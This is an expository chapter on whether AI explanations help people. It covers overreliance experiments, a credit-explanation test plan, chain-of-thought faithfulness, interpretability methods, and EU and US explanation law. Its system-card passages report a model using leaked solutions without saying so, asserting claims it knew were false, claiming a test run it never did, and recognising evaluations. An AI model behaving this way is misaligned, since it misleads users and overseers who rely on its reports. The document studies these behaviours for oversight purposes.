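An accurate explanation is useful only if it helps someone do something, and researchers seldom test whether it does. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 that mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract. Of these, 128, or 0.7 percent of the total, included a study with people.

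The true share is probably higher, since a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested explanations with users. They point out that even if their own count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7 percent.

Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the doctors or pilots the system was meant for. Others measured only whether people said they found the system explainable. A refused applicant might say they did and still not know what to do next.

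### Why total accuracy can mislead

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, so a survey about trust cannot measure it. Researchers have to show people some wrong outputs and count how often people accept them.

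Suppose loan officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The table shows what might happen when the bank adds explanations that make every recommendation more persuasive.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 82 | 82 |
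| Overreliance | 40% | 70% |

The officers make the same number of correct decisions, but they have become much worse at catching the model's mistakes. If the model had been right 95 times out of 100, the explanations would have seemed to improve their work. When a study reports only total accuracy, readers can't tell whether explanations improved people's judgement or made them more likely to follow the model.

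### Experiments on catching wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this weakness in earlier research in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Explanations had improved people's decisions, but always in tasks where the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. So they recruited 1,626 people online for tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence (its estimate of how likely it was to be right). Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

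On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. Accuracy was 89 percent when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three tasks. They tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations caught more of the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of those mistakes were obvious, so people learned to rely on the AI less.

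Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, looked for conditions in which explanations would work. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting it, so an explanation should help if it makes checking much easier. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

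Showing the path measurably reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, but not in small and medium-sized ones. The same path written out as "left, up, right" was laborious to follow and worked no better than no explanation. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody in a group of only 15 people accepted a wrong answer.

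These mazes suited explanations unusually well, because a path out of a maze proves that the exit is right, and every wrong answer in the experiments came with a visible mistake. An explanation of a credit score can show how much income and debt contributed to the model's prediction, but not whether the applicant will repay. It may look reasonable even when the model wrongly predicts a default.

In a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps over the X-rays, showing which areas the model had relied on. Each clinician judged two cases without AI,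 six with it, and one after a colleague's advice.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians started at about 73 percent accuracy. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not help the clinicians recover from that loss.

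Those heat maps correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, because they highlighted bones, whose density indicates a patient's age, and not the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity but be useless to readers who do not know what the highlighting means or do not stop to think about it. The trial tested only heat maps and written cases, and doctors might be more careful or more hurried with real patients.

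Some studies cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but the clinicians saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have looked like an improvement.

Reviews of the whole field are inconclusive. From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. An intervention had a positive effect on this kind of reliance in seven studies, a negative effect in five, and no clear effect in six. The review counted studies instead of pooling their results in a meta-analysis, so a small study has as much weight as a large one. The interventions were also not limited to explanations. Twenty of the studies tested novices,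 so the review offers little evidence about loan officers or doctors.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

The experiments' results are reasonably consistent if we consider how easily readers could have used the explanation to discover that the AI was wrong.

| Task | Could the explanation reveal a mistake? | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | Yes, at a glance | Fell |
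| Large maze, written directions | Yes, with much effort | No clear change |
| Small maze, highlighted path | Yes, but solving the maze was just as easy | No clear change |
| Beer reviews and logic questions | Seldom, as it mostly argued for the AI's answer | Rose |
| Book reviews | Seldom, but most mistakes were obvious anyway | Fell |
| Chest X-rays, heat map | Yes, for someone who knew how to read it | No clear improvement |

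Explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard, checking the explanation is easy, and the reader has a reason to check. They can increase overreliance when they only make the answer more persuasive. The book reviews show that other things matter too, such as how obvious the AI's mistakes are.

For a loan officer, a chart of weighted factors is probably closer to the beer reviews than to the maze. A short list of the figures the model used, shown next to the applicant's payslip and bank statement, would be more like the highlighted path because the officer could spot a wrong figure in seconds. This would catch wrong data but not a badly designed model. None of these experiments tested refused applicants, who need to find errors and work out what to do next rather than decide whether to accept the answer. A bank would have to test separately whether an explanation helps them do this.

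### A minimum test plan

A bank that wants to call its credit decisions explainable should do at least the following:

1. Write down the explanation method, its settings and the reference applicant before using them. Someone outside the lending division should approve the choice, and every letter should name the reference.
2. Run the software on a scorecard whose reasons are known, and reject it if it gets them wrong.
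3. Draw 500 refusals at random. Rerun the model with each change that the letters state, and check that correcting the main reason raises the score more than correcting any other. A few failures of the second check are normal because facts interact, but frequent ones need investigating.
4. Scramble the model and explain the same refusals again. If the reasons hardly change, reject the method.
5. Repeat the explanations with a second method and another plausible reference. Where the main reason changes, list the reasons without ranking them.
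6. Divide loan officers at random into four groups. Give one group the model's recommendations alone, another the recommendations with the model's confidence, a third the explanations as well, and the last explanations with the reasons shuffled. Include wrong recommendations, and count separately how often officers accept right and wrong ones.
7. Give volunteers like the bank's applicants a refusal letter and a set of personal finances to compare it with. Put a wrong figure in some letters. Record how many people find it, and how many can say what would have led to approval. Compare them with people who get a letter without an explanation.
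8. Decide beforehand which results would make the bank change or drop its explanations, publish the results, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

The group with shuffled reasons shows whether the content of an explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which doctors chose insulin doses without knowing that the explanations they saw were faulty. If loan officers accept as many recommendations with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. The bank should tell participants afterwards that some reasons were shuffled, and use past cases so that no real applicant is harmed.

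The test with loan officers is the most expensive part. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40 to 30 percent, the bank would need about 350 judgements of wrong recommendations in each group. If each officer saw ten wrong recommendations among 50, that would take 35 officers per group, and somewhat more because one officer's judgements tend to resemble each other. A small lender could share the cost with others that use the same software. The first five steps need no volunteers, so even a small lender has little excuse for skipping them.

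## Explaining language models

Most of that test plan would not work if the bank replaced its credit model with a chatbot. A chatbot has no fixed list of inputs, and it may answer a customer's question about her debts with 300 words instead of a number.

Feature attribution becomes unwieldy for language models. Each word of the answer depends on everything before it, so attributing a 300-word answer to the words of a 500-word question would give 150,000 shares. There is also no obvious reference for comparison. The bank could compare an applicant with someone who owes €5,000, but it is hard to say what an ordinary question would be. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that scores for single words miss interactions between words. If a model checks a claim about a person, for example, a score for the person's name does not show that the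 model matched it with the same name in the evidence.

The older methods still work when a language model makes a single decision. A bank that used one to approve or refuse loans could change the income in the application and run the model again. It would have to repeat each run many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

To explain longer answers, companies mostly offer text that the model itself has written. This can be a justification of the answer or a chain of thought, the steps the model writes before answering. Sun judges such explanations by whether they are faithful (the usual word for fidelity in research on language models), plausible to readers and useful for what readers want to do. Because language models write fluently, their explanations can easily be plausible without being faithful or useful.

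### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A language model's chain of thought can influence its answer rather than only justify it afterwards, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, it probably did not depend on that reasoning.

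Those experiments can't show whether the reasoning leaves something out. For that, researchers plant an influence and look for it in the text. The version in *CRoS* (2026) works like this:

1. Ask the model questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular option.
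3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

*CRoS* uses open-ended questions so that the model rarely reaches the suggested answer by chance. A second language model counts the results. Suppose the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, switches to the hinted answer on 200 of these, and acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200. Its score is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. The other 500 correctly answered questions are excluded because there is no evidence that the hint affected them.

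The score doesn't measure how often hints succeed. A model that switched its answer on only 20 questions and acknowledged the hint on five of them would also score 25 percent, although it would be much harder to mislead. A company should therefore publish both the score and how often hints succeed.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without this training, but the comparison covered only one type of hint and one set of questions. The training seems to help, but in most of Anthropic's cases the reader would still not have learned what changed the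 answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since reasoning that leaves out one influence may still describe others correctly. Searching the text for the hint can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that did not affect its reasoning. The objection is fair, so a score of 25 percent does not make the other 75 percent of the explanations false. But in every case the score counts, the hint changed the answer, and a customer deciding whether to trust the answer needs that fact more than any of the others.

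A model's written reasoning explains its answer more reliably on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as it might for a long calculation. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing steps long after settling on an answer. A reader should therefore put more trust in the working for a hard calculation than in a long justification of an answer the model could have given immediately.

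### Newer models

Some of the newest evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test similar to the hint test. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose solutions were in the files, for example in a newer version of the software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. Three other Claude models did so more often. Another three did so less often, but the sample was too small to distinguish Mythos 5.1 from them.

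This test examined the final message, not the chain of thought, so its figure cannot be compared with the 25 percent from 2025. The figure is closer to what customers experience, because they read the final message. A customer who gets a working repair with no mention of its source will assume the model worked it out.

In one case in the same system card, the reasoning was more honest than the answer. Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed instructions to assert false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its chain of thought identified the claim as false and justified going along with it as "low-harm". Anyone who could read the reasoning would have known not to believe the answer. So embarrassing content in a chain of thought can be valuable evidence, though its absence proves little.

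Reasoning may also become harder to read. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was denser and harder to interpret. A company could reward the model for writing clear and sensible steps, but the model might then learn to write steps that score well even if they don't reflect how it reached the answer. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that it still did not train on the chain of thought.

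### Features and circuits

Researchers can also look at the numbers inside the model. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. One number usually means little by itself, because a model represents a concept such as "Texas" as a pattern across many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these patterns. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), it breaks an activation down into a weighted combination of vectors from a dictionary it learned in training, and people label the vectors later. "Sparse" means each activation uses only a few of these vectors. One activation might be roughly 3 times vector 812 plus 2 times vector 4,070. If vector 812 appears whenever a text is about Texas, researchers label it "Texas" and call it a feature.

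A circuit is a chain of features that influence one another and finally the output. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a well-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They then proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder.
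2. They recorded which features were active. "Dallas" and "Texas" were among them, as were features that promote naming a capital.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with the features for naming a capital promoted "Austin". A more direct path also led from "Dallas" to "Austin".
4. They went back to the original model and replaced the "Texas" pattern with the one for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

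Changing a model's internal pattern gives stronger evidence of how it reached an answer than reading its chain of thought, because a model can write "Dallas is in Texas" without using that fact. If the answer changes in the expected way, the pattern helped produce it.

The method does not work nearly as well on most prompts. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured only part of the computation. The prompts were also not a random sample of what customers ask. A one-word completion of a sentence is much easier to trace than 300 words of advice.

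Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised a different doubt in March 2025. It had tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. On unfamiliar kinds of request, the features did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, trained for a single task. The result suggests that the features had lost some of the information in the activation, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders may still help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because it detects only what it was trained to detect.

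### Turning activations into sentences

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One reads an activation and writes a description of it, and the other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, which is the average of

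‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. If an activation had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the reconstruction was 2 and 1, the error would be (3 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 1. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

However, the formula does not reward truth, so a description can help with the reconstruction and still include false statements. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that these descriptions contain false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training does not make them less common. The method also begins by training the first model on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, so a description may partly reflect what such a summary would plausibly contain.

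Still, the descriptions can contain information that the model does not give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for facts about a text, such as the writer's native language, phrasing the question in 32 ways. They gave it either the text or only descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading the text. For almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

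An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this. This is a good way to use an unreliable tool, because a description only has to suggest where to look, and the researchers can then examine the data themselves.

### Looking inside before a release

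Anthropic used such methods to assess several models before releasing them in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, researchers derived patterns for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who felt them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, reports that strengthening the patterns for positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while strengthening those for negative emotions made it take fewer. Like the swap of Texas for California, this experiment tested the effect of changing the model's activations.

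Another use was to check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* cites Anthropic's finding that descriptions of a model's activations referred to an evaluation on 26 percent of problems in a programming benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Some of these descriptions may be wrong, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The difference is a reason to doubt that test results predict everyday behaviour. In June, Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

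In September, a Claude model equipped with a natural language autoencoder searched Mythos 5.1 conversations for places where the activations seemed to differ from what Mythos had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. In one case, Mythos had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tool for running code. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

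The conversation itself shows that no test took place. The descriptions also suggest that the model invented the result and was not just confused. But the first half of a natural language autoencoder learned from summaries of preceding text, and an accurate summary of this conversation would also say that nobody ran the game. The phrase could therefore describe the conversation rather than anything the model represented about its own claim. Researchers could test this by changing the relevant part of the activation and checking whether the false claim disappears.

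In other cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If the descriptions were right, a reader of the chain of thought would have seen deliberation that had no effect on the decision.

Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment and released the model. The findings cannot show how common the patterns are, because the search covered conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of those conversations came from an early version of the model, so the released version may behave better or worse. The assessment is evidence that Anthropic looked inside its model, but an outsider would also want to know what finding would have delayed the release.

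Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a similar section in Anthropic's November system card, so the practice has continued. Outsiders can try the method, because Anthropic has published the code and a website for exploring several open models. But they cannot repeat the findings about Claude without access to its activations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how verifiable Anthropic's June report was and compared it with reports by OpenAI and Google, but did not evaluate the models directly.

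### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Customers mostly see an answer followed by reasons for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such reasons are arguments for the answer and need not describe how the model arrived at it. But nine of the 16 people the researchers watched use ChatGPT took its responses to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Those who firmly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models.

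Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| Theta's response | Accepted the answer when it was right | Accepted the answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
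| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People very often accepted Theta's wrong answers even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources worked better, raising acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

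Which response is best depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, people gave the most correct final answers with sources alone, 52.6 percent compared with 51.5 percent for sources with explanations. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90 percent of the time, the figures would be about 69 percent for sources alone and 74 percent with explanations, so the explanations would seem worth adding. But people who saw explanations would still accept more of the wrong answers. A company that gives medical or financial advice might reasonably prefer sources alone, despite fewer correct answers overall, if the mistakes are serious.

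Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

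Sources can help only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but opened none. More careful participants may have been more likely to open sources, which would exaggerate the benefit. The links were also real and mostly accurate, whereas links to irrelevant or invented pages could make a wrong answer look better supported.

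### Putting the evidence next to the answer

The user study in Sun's thesis made the evidence easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong, and half came with a certainty below 50 percent. Participants had five minutes per claim to use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Two documents the model had relied on were available in the same window at a click.

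Warren and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. The first saw reasons for the verdict, the second saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and the third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
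| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues had hoped that explaining uncertainty would reduce overreliance, but some participants found those explanations confusing. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

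The last row shows a clearer effect. People who got written reasons opened fewer documents, presumably because the reasons seemed enough. They still read far more than Kim's participants. Across all groups, 64 percent of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. People probably read so much partly because the documents were in the same window, but the task also invited them to check, and "do more research" was an easy way to avoid committing themselves.

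Readers can also misjudge evidence. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible without knowing where the numbers came from. A company should therefore show each source's name with the passage.

Both experiments used explanations from older models, GPT-4o and the fairly small Qwen2.5-14B. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but their explanations for the remaining mistakes may be more persuasive.

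### A promise a company could keep

No company can truthfully promise that its language model will tell users the real reasons for every answer. The model's own account may leave out what tipped the answer, circuits cover too little, and descriptions of activations contain false claims. A company can still promise to show evidence, to measure how much the reasoning leaves out and to avoid training that would make it less informative. It might write:

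> Our assistant gives reasons for its answers, but those reasons may not show how the model reached the answers, and we will say so wherever the reasons appear. When the assistant answers from documents, we will show the relevant passages and their sources beside the answer. Before we release a model, an outside laboratory will test it with hints we have not seen, until the hints have changed at least 400 answers. We will publish how often the hints changed an answer and how often the reasoning acknowledged them. If the rate of acknowledgement is more than ten percentage points lower than for our previous model, we will tell customers before they switch. We will not reward our models for how their reasoning looks. When we use evidence from inside a model to justify a release, we will publish how we selected the conversations we examined and whether an experiment on the model confirmed the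 finding.

With 400 changed answers, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, so a drop of ten would rarely be due to chance. The hints have to be secret because a company could otherwise train its model to mention those hints. Even with secret hints, the test covers only influences that somebody can plant in a question, not, for example, a preference the model picked up in training.

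The promise about rewards is the hardest to check because it concerns training that outsiders never see. The laboratory would need access to the training records, or at least to the engineers.

A bank that must give applicants reasons for its decisions can make stronger promises about those reasons if a scorecard makes the decision and the language model only drafts the letter. Ordinary software can then check every figure and reason in the letter against the scorecard before the bank sends it.

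## Laws and audits that make promises enforceable

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not they ever promised to. Companies in the EU must explain certain automated decisions to people who ask. A refused applicant can sue a lender for breaching such a duty, which she could rarely do over a statement of principles. But the duty helps her only if it covers the decision and somebody can check whether the lender has met it.

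### Five years over a €10 phone contract

The leading European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her that information.

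Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain why the operator had turned her down. The company went to court, arguing that disclosing anything more would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled for CK. The decision was final, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it. The city thought the company had told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the city's refusal in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

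The Court of Justice answered in February 2025. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People may contest a decision that a company bases solely on automated processing and that seriously affects them.
2. They cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for it.
3. They therefore have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, including which data the company used.
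4. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula fails this requirement, and so does a detailed description of every step.
5. A complicated model does not excuse the company from explaining.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so the bank's notice about an income of €2,450 would probably satisfy the Court, while the Shapley formula would not. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must be faithful to the model. A letter that gave low income as the reason when the result depended mostly on the postcode would break the law, even if the letter was clear.

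CK could not easily have proved such a mismatch herself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice left most of the checking to officials. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot decide this in advance, as an Austrian provision did by generally putting trade secrets first.

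This partly answers the objection that a bank can pick a convenient explanation because outsiders cannot run its model. A judge who has the formula and an expert's help can test the bank's explanation. But a judge gets involved only if somebody sues, and CK, whose two-year contract would have cost €240, was still trying to enforce her 2019 victory more than five years later.

The right also depends on the decision being "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed one loophole by holding that a score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank may still fall outside the rule if its loan officers seriously reconsider each score, but should not if they simply follow the model's recommendation. An applicant who is refused will struggle to show which of these her bank does.

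### The AI Act's explanation duty and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains the right to an explanation described in Recital 171. It covers some decisions that the GDPR misses, because it applies even if a person made the final decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. High-risk systems include software for scoring people's credit or screening job applicants. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so someone like CK would still rely on the GDPR.

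It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 of the AI Act in December 2026, and a court may have to decide. Most of the act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days before that. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the timetable change covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August. But the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed part. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet, so it has nothing to explain. A credit applicant could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had meant to.

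The main dates are clearer. The table combines dates from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, by Danish Standards.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; disclosing deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
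| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems built into products |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would make several common promises specific. Developers must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation, is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on what each member state has enacted.

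Danish Standards reasonably justifies the delay on the grounds that companies should have the technical standards before they have to comply. An engineer who must show that a model is "appropriately" accurate needs to know how to measure that. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the EU wanted to reduce the regulatory burden. The largest postponement came two years after the act passed, whereas critics had worried that ethics codes would hold off legislation. For some systems, the delay may last beyond the new deadline. As adopted in 2024, the act exempted most high-risk systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design changed significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves with the deadline, a bank has a reason to install its new credit model before December 2027.

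According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new law gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This amendment could help applicants sooner. A bank often cannot tell whether it refuses one ethnic group more than another, because it has no lawful way to record applicants' ethnicity.

### The American refusal notice

American lenders had to explain refusals long before anyone wrote AI principles. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* traces the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a law against discrimination. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or changes its terms for the worse must give the customer a reason. Having to write down a reason was meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate.

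Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement must be specific, give the principal reasons, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). The lender has 30 days to send the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The rule applies even if the applicant does not know that a model was involved, and whether or not a person made the final decision. The American rule goes further than the GDPR because it covers decisions that people make, though Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these too.

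The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that a lender that uses AI may not tick the nearest reason on the list if that reason is inaccurate or too general. For example, if a model lowers someone's score because of where they shop, "insufficient income" would be false, and "purchasing history" would probably be too vague to help. A lender also remains responsible when it uses somebody else's model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes.

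The regulator's current position is harder to establish. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* reports that in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a number of guidance documents, many of them about this act or Regulation B. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new CFPB circular, 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, told lenders they remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use complex models. The trade magazine may have the year wrong, because the CFPB gave the same advice in Circular 2022-03, in May 2022. The uncertainty matters less because circulars only interpret the rule. Regulation B itself requires specific and accurate reasons, and lenders must still comply with it when the CFPB withdraws its advice.

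Regulation B requires less than the bank's notice contained. Under the official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how many more years would have been enough. The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely qualified, or with the average among all applicants.

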